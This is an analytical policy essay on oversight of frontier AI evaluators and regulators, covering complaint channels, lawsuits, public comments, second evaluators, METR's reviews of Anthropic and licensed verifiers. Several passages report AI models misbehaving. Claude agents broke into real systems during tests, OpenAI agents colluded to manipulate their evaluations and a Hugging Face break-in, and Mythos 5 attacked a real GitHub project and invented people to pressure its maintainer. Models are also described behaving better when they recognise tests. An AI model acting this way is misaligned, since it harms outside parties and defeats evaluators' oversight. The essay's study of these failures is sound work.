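| What happens next | The AI Office must take the complaint into account. It may pass it to a national authority if the complainant agrees. | The complainant gets a reference number. The office examines the complaint in confidence, and says so if it is ineligible or outside its remit. |

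The main gap is that the complaint channels don't cover everyone who might find a breach. Suppose a university biologist finds that a frontier model will coach an amateur through making a toxin. Article 55 of the AI Act requires testing for such risks, but she can't use the general tool because, according to PPC Land, it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. She can't use the other channel because she doesn't sell a product built on the model. She can still write to the Commission or try to get the scientific panel to issue an alert, but nobody has to reply.

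Companies that do qualify have good reasons not to complain. A downstream provider complains in its own name about a supplier it depends on, and that supplier can get access to the file to defend itself. The Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing it. PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies complain, which seems right. A start-up that discovers a dangerous flaw in its supplier's model may prefer to switch suppliers rather than complain.

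Neither route sets a deadline for a substantive answer. In competition law, if a complainant persists after the Commission says it intends to drop a case, the Commission must reject the complaint in a formal decision, which the complainant can challenge in court. But if the Commission never opens proceedings after a downstream provider complains, the provider may have nothing to appeal. A duty to decide each eligible complaint within, say, three months, with reasons, would take some of the AI Office's staff time and would give complainants a decision they could challenge.

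### A customer's suit over a lost model

A false alarm can also hurt users. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. They lost their main tool when the Commerce Department's June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the order. It asked the judge to annul the order and planned to ask for it to be suspended in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order went beyond the export-control law. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable,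 and existential", because a company that falls behind during a shutdown can't catch up.

Legion would probably have had standing, since it could point to a contract and a team that couldn't work. Its legal arguments would have faced the same limits on judicial review as Anthropic's. But the government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

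The suit is still a useful example because Anthropic never went to court over this order. It was negotiating, and when reporters asked about Legion's case, it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working on a solution. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may accept a bad decision quietly, while its customers have less to lose by suing. But customers, like the developer, would sue to get the model back, so their suits don't help when the regulator has been too lenient. The order also cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the two models at the time. It didn't sue, and it is hard to imagine a British government body doing so.

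### The group that beat a permissive rule

Outsiders can sometimes win against a rule they think is too lax, as the group Beyond GM did in England in June 2026. The rule concerned "precision-bred" organisms, which are gene-edited organisms whose changes could also have come from traditional breeding. Regulations that took effect in November 2025 exempted such plants in England from most controls on genetically modified crops, and food made from them doesn't need a label.

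Beyond GM, two organic farmers and a food journalist sued the government. Organic farmers have to keep genetically modified material out of their supply chains, and without labels they can't easily tell where it is. In *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (2026), the High Court rejected three of the four grounds. Mr Justice Johnson accepted that the farmers' certification would become harder and more expensive to keep, but not that this breached their human rights. He also found that the government didn't have to study the effects on protected wildlife sites, because that duty applies to plans precise enough for somebody to work out their effects on a particular site, and the regulations were too general. A duty to assess the effects of a law on frontier models could fail to apply for the same reason.

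The claimants won because officials had wrongly told the minister that he could require labels only on seeds. The 2023 act behind the regulations let him require the tracing and labelling of everything made from the plants. The judge thought there were strong arguments for making more enquiries before going ahead, but said that this was the minister's choice and that the decision might have survived if the minister had understood his powers. The court found the decision irrational because there was a real possibility that he would then have looked at other options. It did not decide whether unlabelled gene-edited food is a good idea.

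The court's decisions on timing and costs helped make the lawsuit possible. The government argued that the group had filed too slowly, although it was within the three-month limit. The judge rejected this, partly because the government itself had asked for extra time, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. The court also treated the claim as an environmental one under the Aarhus Convention, as FarmingUK's *Gene-editing laws face High Court showdown in May* reported. That normally limits what a losing claimant must pay towards the other side's costs to £5,000 for an individual or £10,000 for an organisation. In June, the UK Supreme Court heard an appeal from a claimant who had lost this protection because the Court of Appeal decided that the claim wasn't environmental. A challenge to a decision about AI would rarely qualify, so a small group that lost might owe the government's full legal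 bill.

The claimants' win hasn't yet changed the policy. The judge left the remedy to a later hearing, due in November according to *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026). Meanwhile the government made the decision again and kept the policy, and a second lawsuit followed. *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*, by GMWatch, a campaign site that opposes genetically modified crops, describes documents from that lawsuit. A farming minister who had been in office for 11 days made the new decision on 23 June, after a meeting that reportedly lasted about 15 minutes. Two days later the government argued in court that there was now little point in annulling the regulations. It maintains that officials told the minister to accept the judgment and think again with an open mind. The claimants say the officials briefed him poorly and created false urgency.

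This pattern is common. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases of people challenging the use of AI, from students' exam grades to police software. Institutions often resisted by denying harm, limiting who could complain, or making a partial concession and then delaying. The researchers advise campaigners to treat the period after a victory as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. They chose well-documented cases, so their sample can't show how often challenges succeed, but the advice fits Beyond GM.

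A trade agreement may change England's system more than the judgment does. HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026) explains that England will revoke the system in October 2029 and adopt the EU's, with extra record-keeping and some labelling expected from March 2028.

### Comments on a draft rule

Beyond GM had taken part in the consultations before the regulations were made. If officials had published their view that the minister could require labels only on seeds, somebody could have pointed out the mistake with little effort. Commenting on a draft is the easiest way to correct a wrong rule, because nobody has yet built a business around it and no official has to admit to having enforced it.

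American agencies usually have to publish draft rules, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. The US government's recent decisions on frontier models mostly bypassed this process. Agencies can make voluntary frameworks without it, and Congress exempted export controls from it. The European Commission normally takes feedback on draft secondary legislation for four weeks, and in March 2026 it published a draft of its procedure for investigating general-purpose models.

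It is harder to tell whether comments change rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined about 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001 and nearly 1,700 comments on them. Coders recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule moved in that direction from the draft. Rules tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what others wanted. Businesses also sent more than half of the comments, while public-interest groups sent about 6%.

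The imbalance was greater in a study of 90 standards for toxic air pollution by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). Industry supplied about four fifths of the comments, and public-interest groups didn't comment on roughly half of the rules. Industry also had nearly all the recorded contacts with officials before the drafts came out, when changes are easiest.

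Sending more comments doesn't seem to make up for this. Steven Balla and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood?*, studied 1,049 mass campaigns during 22 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings between 2012 and 2016. In a mass campaign, an organisation's supporters send the same or nearly the same text. The agency acknowledged the campaigns but was less likely to change a rule in response to them than in response to detailed technical comments.

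These studies suggest that comments, like appeals, are better at finding rules that are too strict than rules that are too lax. A regulator or evaluator that wants to find lax rules may have to pay for the work, for instance by funding an independent group to write the technical case for a stricter draft. The studies don't prove that business lobbying made rules worse. Companies know more than anyone else about what a rule will cost, so a change they ask for may correct a false assumption about a factory. The agency may also have planned the change anyway.

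### Faked and machine-written comments

The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. An investigation by New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them. The marketing firms they hired to collect people's support mostly made it up or copied names from old lists. Another 9.3 million, mostly on the other side, used invented identities, and a single 19-year-old student sent most of these with automated software. The agency, which had said that it gave weight to legal and factual arguments rather than to numbers, repealed the rule. Its approach made the fraud less effective, but it also gave millions of real people little reason to write.

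Those texts were crude, and researchers found many of them by looking for repeated phrases. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed that this method would soon stop working. He used a language model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to health insurance for poor people in Idaho, and submitted them to the federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal. Volunteers who tried to identify them did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials, who removed them. Language models have improved a great deal since then.

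In a more recent case, southern California's regional air-quality agency proposed in 2025 to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan, which its board rejected in June by seven votes to five. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a consultant had run the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy tools. When agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they knew nothing about the messages. Whether the people named had agreed to the comments mattered more to the agency than whether AI had written them. Board members also had other reasons to vote no, including the cost to homeowners, so nobody can tell whether the comments decided the vote.

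The agency can deal with that problem by checking the identities of a random sample of commenters. If it wrote to 200 of them and 60 replied that they had never sent a comment, it could conclude that at least about 30% of the comments were forged (24% to 37%, at 95% confidence). The true share would probably be higher, since invented people don't reply. Stricter checks, such as a government login for every commenter, would put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including employees of the developer. Identity checks don't stop real people from sending text written by software, but that is legitimate.

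An agency that wants to know what the public thinks can choose whom to ask. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, selected about 450 volunteers who resembled the population, and had them discuss scam advertisements online in small groups. They favoured making platforms verify their advertisers, and the legislature passed a law along those lines that summer. Because the agency selects the participants, nobody can flood the panel with their supporters. This is a sensible way to learn how much risk people will accept from a model in return for its benefits, but a poor way to find an error in a test of hacking ability, because the few specialists who would notice one are unlikely to be among 450 random people.

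The best way to find errors is to require regulators and evaluators to answer arguments, however many people make them. American courts already enforce such a duty on government agencies, and under it one person's good argument counts for more than many copies of a slogan. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend a plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts between states, because the agency hadn't properly answered commenters who asked whether its calculations would hold if some states dropped out.

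A language model can now produce ten thousand different points, most of them plausible but wrong, and an agency that has to answer each one will never finish. The agency will probably have to use language models too. It could use them to group the comments, publish a list of the distinct arguments with a reply to each, and give people two weeks to object that theirs is missing. Courts would then have to accept that a reply to a group of similar comments answers all of them.

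### How often outside reviewers disagree

Social media offers the largest body of data on what happens when outsiders can get a decision reviewed. Since 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has let users take a platform's decision about a post or account to a certified private body. They can ask for their own posts to be restored, or complain that the platform left up something harmful they had reported. The body's decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith.

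Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that reviews platforms' decisions about posts, published figures for April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the nearly 3,000 cases where its staff saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% when a user wanted a removed post back and 63% when somebody wanted a post taken down. Among the decisions people challenged, those to leave a post up (the equivalent of a missed danger) were therefore found wrong at least as often as those to remove one (the equivalent of a false alarm).

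From October 2025 to September 2026 the body disagreed with platforms in 74% of nearly 5,000 cases, according to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*. The rate was 86% in the roughly 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left up. Those cases explain little of the rise, since the rate without them would still have been about 71%. Other bodies report rates from about half to more than 80%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives 52% of closed cases for the first half of 2025. The platforms' own staff reversed a smaller share, 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

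People who appeal aren't a random sample, so a rate like 52% does not mean that platforms get half of their decisions wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 20,000 of them by mistake. If one in 100 of the wrongly treated users appeals, and one in 5,000 of the rest, the reviewers get 200 bad decisions and 196 good ones. They will reverse about half, although the platform was wrong only 2% of the time. A high reversal rate does show that appeals catch real errors. To estimate how many errors there are, a reviewer would have to examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

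The data have other weaknesses. In the earlier period, Appeals Centre Europe decided 72% of its cases for the user by default because the platform never provided the content, mostly in disputes over suspended accounts. Platforms therefore influenced which cases the reviewers could examine. The bodies also have a financial interest in attracting users. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the funding model rewards quantity over quality, because all eleven bodies are currently free for users and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Nobody has shown that this incentive biases the rulings, but a body that often sided with platforms would presumably attract fewer users.

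A ruling for the user often doesn't change the platform's decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares reports from five dispute settlement bodies. Two of the writers work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in about 90% of cases involving TikTok, but in only about 13% of those involving Meta's platforms.

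## Second evaluators, and checks on the evaluators themselves

Lawsuits and complaints start only when somebody suspects a mistake. A second evaluator can test a model before anyone suspects one, so it can find dangers that nobody would have complained about. How much it helps depends on what happens when the two evaluators disagree and how often they make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of two evaluators

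Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described the basic trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), a paper on how organisations choose projects. If any one manager can approve a project, the organisation accepts more good projects and more bad ones than if every manager had to agree.

Suppose two evaluators each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. If either can stop a release, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time (20% of 20%). Together they catch 96% of dangerous models, but they also wrongly stop 19% of safe ones, because a safe model has to pass both tests. If both have to object to stop a release, they catch only 64% of dangerous models and wrongly stop 1% of safe ones.

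Real evaluators' mistakes are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.5 has the same effect as the second evaluator copying the first one's verdict on half of the models and judging the rest independently. The share of dangerous models that both miss would then be 12% instead of 4%. If either evaluator can stop a release, together they catch 88% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 14.5% of safe ones.

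Here is what those rates would mean for 100 models, of which five are dangerous.

| Who can stop a release | Dangerous models stopped, out of 5 | Safe models stopped, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator working alone | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Either of two, independent mistakes | 4.8 | 18.1 |
| Either of two, correlation of 0.5 | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Two together, independent mistakes | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Two together, correlation of 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
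| Any two of three, independent mistakes | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Giving a second, independent evaluator the power to stop releases catches 0.8 more dangerous models and holds up 8.6 more safe ones, or about eleven safe models for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile if the dangerous model could black out a city and the safe ones are delayed by a month. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the second evaluator would hold up about 56 more safe models for each additional dangerous one it caught.

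A correlation of 0.5 between the evaluators' mistakes halves both the extra catches and the extra false alarms, so there are still eleven extra false alarms for each extra catch. The second evaluator still costs just as much to hire. But the two kinds of mistake needn't be equally correlated. Two evaluators could miss the same dangerous models but, because their software has different bugs, wrongly flag different safe ones. In the worst case, they would together catch 80% of dangerous models, no more than one evaluator alone, and wrongly flag 19% of safe ones.

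A third evaluator can improve on both rates, and it only needs to evaluate the models on which the first two disagree, about 19 in every 100. This works only if the third evaluator's mistakes are reasonably independent too. All of these rates are invented. The real ones are unknown because nobody knows which of the models already on the market are dangerous.

### Why evaluators make the same mistakes

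Software engineers once hoped that teams writing the same program separately would make independent errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having 27 students at two universities write a program to the same specification. The programs rarely failed in a million test runs, but they failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs were hard for everybody.

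AI evaluators also often use the same tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. A second evaluator using the same partner's tests could have repeated the error and taken the matching result as confirmation.

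Evaluators also tend to use AI models to grade results, since no team can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than chance. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, makes the same point about AI agents that review scientific work. He suggests choosing reviewers built on different models and recording each judgment before the reviewers see one another's, which evaluators could easily do too.

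There aren't many capable evaluators to choose from, either. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, is one of four outside assessors that OpenAI signed up in November, and is the group the UK AI Security Institute wanted to review an accident in the institute's own testing. If METR tends to make a particular mistake, all three will be exposed to it, though each may think it is getting an independent view.

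The shared mistake that is hardest for evaluators to avoid comes from models recognising tests. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, its main disagreement was that the results may be weaker if models notice they are being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same problem among its limitations. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, ten evaluators with ten different tests could all pass it.

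Agents can spoil each other's tests. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation in the summer's hacking evaluations found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. In such a case, a tester who counts 1,200 separate results may have only a handful of independent ones.

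Evaluators can reduce these correlations by writing their own tests, using different AI graders, and studying different kinds of evidence. A team that examines a model's internal workings, for instance, may notice something that a team watching its behaviour can't. OpenAI has gone some way towards this by giving its four assessors different topics, but this means that none of them checks another's work.

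### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. METR agreed with that conclusion in each of three reviews this year, but it found serious problems with the evidence.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI doing research and development by itself. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, which a second evaluator with access only to the developer's file could not have run.

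The October review had no such evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

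That agreement is temporary. If the main reason for confidence is that a model can't do much, that reason disappears when the model improves.

METR got much more access for its third review. Its researchers had about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

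Anthropic's published report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. The public could not have worked this out. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both of Anthropic's descriptions are defensible, but only the private one would have worried readers.

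Even then, readers couldn't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had redacted so much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors speed up too. That is a fair reason to hide the causes, but a weaker reason to round down the result.

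The review also came out 113 days after the date it describes. At OpenAI's pace, two new versions would be released in that time. METR had no power to stop a release, so a developer that disliked its conclusions could go ahead with the release.

Preparing for a second evaluator's review can reveal mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases like the hacking tests described earlier and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to send to METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

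### The UK institute's own accident

In July 2026 an evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, itself needed checking. On the morning of the 28th, its security monitors detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. While trying to solve a hacking exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had also invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

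AISI's *Incident Report* covers a staff review of all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one long campaign, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took the other two. One agent left messages on GitHub telling others how to reuse its fake accounts. Later agents reused them, so the runs weren't independent of each other.

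The institute accepted much of the blame. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which evaluators commonly do to measure the worst a model can do. The instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the model couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. The institute also wasn't monitoring the tests as they ran. But it found that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

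The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. The institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked as often as before. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, against 0% to 13% for three other models. Those replays all started from one point in the transcript, so Mythos 5 wouldn't necessarily attack strangers in 83% of tests. But the other models' lower rates from the same point make it hard to blame the attack entirely on the institute's settings.

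The institute had the logs and knew how it had set up the exercise, while Anthropic knew how it had trained Mythos 5 and could compare it with its other models. Neither could establish when, or whether, the model understood that its targets were real. Newer Claude models attacked less in the institute's replays but more often said that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they believed it was a test.

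Each organisation had an obvious reason to blame the other, but both published findings that embarrassed themselves, which makes those findings more believable. However, each chose which questions to ask. The institute therefore said it would ask METR for an independent review, but it had not settled the review's scope when it published its report.

### Joint tests between governments

The international network of AI safety institutes has run several exercises in which members test the same model. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. A later round covered ten languages and compared AI graders with human reviewers, and the two didn't always agree. Another, on AI agents, focused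 on how to run such tests rather than on the scores.

That was a sensible place to start, but it doesn't show how often two institutes would reach opposite verdicts on the same model. To find out, each would have to run its own tests independently and submit a verdict before seeing anyone else's. They could publish the rate of disagreement even if they kept the tests secret.

### Terms for a second evaluator

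The best evidence on who should pay evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 factories. For some of the factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had somebody else repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much the payment mattered and how much the repeat measurements did.

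METR takes no fees from developers. Donations pay for its work, according to KSL, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, but an evaluator that loses access to the strongest models soon has little to evaluate. If a public body funded evaluators through a levy on developers, evaluators wouldn't need to charge developers fees, but they could still lose access unless the law guaranteed it.

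Who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays it. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can ask for an outside review of a risk report but hadn't done so for the August one. Random selection would be fairer, but there are so few qualified evaluators that a developer could guess which one would be chosen. A public body could at least choose the evaluator and let the developer object to a conflict of interest.

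What an evaluator can find depends partly on its access to the model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, failed. This was a single experiment with an artificial flaw, but it suggests that evaluators need more access than a customer has.

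In October Anthropic announced three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, they do narrow studies and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was at this level when it reviewed the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and don't need permission to publish. At the top, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compared this to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks, though a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its examiners to leave.

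OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access for evaluators too. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz writes that the November agreements fall short of that, though he thinks the four groups are good choices. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. It may look at unreleased models and training data, and it will publish two reports.

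OpenAI and Anthropic can both require redactions, within limits. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow, predefined categories from METR's work, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are good terms, but if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

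Outside researchers who have no agreement with a developer are in a worse position. To find out whether a model will help make a weapon, they usually have to ask it to. That breaks most companies' terms of use, and a company can close the researcher's account or sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to do either to people who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. That doesn't stop a company from suing, and it isn't clear that getting a chatbot to produce harmful text counts as security research. A law could give researchers a defence if they told the developer first, took no customer data and held back dangerous details for a set period.

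### Licensed verifiers, government testers and insurers

The terms above all depend on the developer's consent. Legislators have mainly considered three ways to make a second opinion compulsory.

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body, licensed by government, that assesses whether a developer keeps risk acceptably low. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire one. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the IVO could see unredacted records at any time, and a developer that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment depends partly on values, and it is strange to leave it to a private firm that the developer pays.

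The states have moved more cautiously. Connecticut will let its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and their certificates will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits failed this year, and a Virginia commission is studying the idea.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay their IVOs, so an IVO with high standards could lose its customers to an easier one. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies had the same incentive to be lenient, and they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that soon collapsed. The problem would probably be worse in AI because so few developers would qualify, and an IVO with only a few clients couldn't afford to lose one.

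Supporters mainly reply that the government sets the outcomes and can take away an IVO's licence, which limits how far an IVO can lower its standards, and that competition should produce better tests than an agency would write. In a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Shana Mansbach of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, compares them to UL, the American laboratory whose mark appears on electrical goods. UL's customers do pay it, and its mark has kept a good reputation for more than a century. But UL began as a project of fire insurers, who lost money when a certified product burned down a building, and electrical goods fail often enough for people to notice a bad certifier. A certifier of frontier models might be careless for years before anything went wrong. Fathom concedes in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that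 the field of independent evaluation is still young.

Governments can also test models themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared who does the auditing in nine American audit systems, from aircraft to company accounts. Public bodies did more of it where the information was sensitive, the risk was uncertain, outsiders could get hurt, and checking a company's claims was expensive. Frontier models meet all four conditions, so the paper recommends that public bodies run the most sensitive tests and that private auditors check governance and security under public supervision. It suggests that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The study didn't measure how well the audits work.

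A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it answers to politicians. It can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its work, as the British institute did because of the June export order. CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year wouldn't pay for hundreds of staff.

The AI Frontiers article's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for the damage has a reason to find out how dangerous a model is, and can charge a careless developer more. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares this to car insurers' discounts for safe driving. A post by LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains when one house becomes more fire-resistant, because the houses around it are safer too. Similarly, an insurer of several developers would care about harms that no single developer has enough reason to prevent.

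However, insurers don't seem to want the job. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed a way to check their customers' defences. So insurers would need somebody to evaluate the models for them. That might well be an IVO, which would then at least have a customer with a reason to want to hear about a model's problems.

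An insurer also has limited reason to worry about the largest disasters. If its policy pays out at most $1 billion, it loses no more from a disaster that does $500 billion of damage than from one that does $1 billion. Once insurance is compulsory, an insurer's refusal can keep a model off the market. A developer can ask a regulator for reasons and appeal, but insurers don't normally have to explain why they turned a customer down. A law that makes insurance compulsory should therefore give developers a last resort, such as a public insurer that charges more.

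The options can work together. A public body could run the tests that involve secrets, assign private evaluators for the rest and pay them from a levy, while insurers use the results to set their prices. Combining the options would cost more than using any one alone, but it would give developers fewer chances to choose their own evaluators.

### Licences, and challenges to certifiers

Licensing is a useful check on IVOs only if the government can withdraw a licence without serious disruption. If two IVOs each assess half of the large developers and one proves incompetent, withdrawing its licence leaves half of those developers without a valid certificate.

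The EU's AI Act has rules for this situation that apply to "notified bodies", the certifiers that check some high-risk AI products before sale. The rules don't cover general-purpose models, which the Commission evaluates itself. If a national authority withdraws a notified body's status, it must give the body a reasonable deadline to suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. The body's other certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the products pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This gives officials less reason to tolerate a bad certifier.

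Article 37 of the Act requires the Commission to investigate when there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence. If the body falls short and its government does nothing, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the body's status. This power is valuable because a government may be reluctant to shut down a certifier that employs its citizens and brings in fees from abroad. The Act doesn't let outsiders demand an investigation, though they can send the Commission their reasons for doubt.

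Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions, including those on certificates they have issued. The Commission's original proposal made the appeal available to parties with "a legitimate interest", but the final text doesn't say who may appeal, which legislators could easily have settled. A company whose product fails is likely to use the procedure, but whether a patient or a rival can appeal against a certificate that a product should not have received may depend on the notified body's own rules.

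### Proficiency tests

A regulator can also test the evaluators. American medical laboratories regularly receive samples whose contents are known to the test's organisers. For most tests, a laboratory gets five samples three times a year and must get at least 80% right. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose the right to do that test. Laboratories may not send the samples to another laboratory or compare results before the deadline, since the samples are meant to measure each laboratory's own skill.

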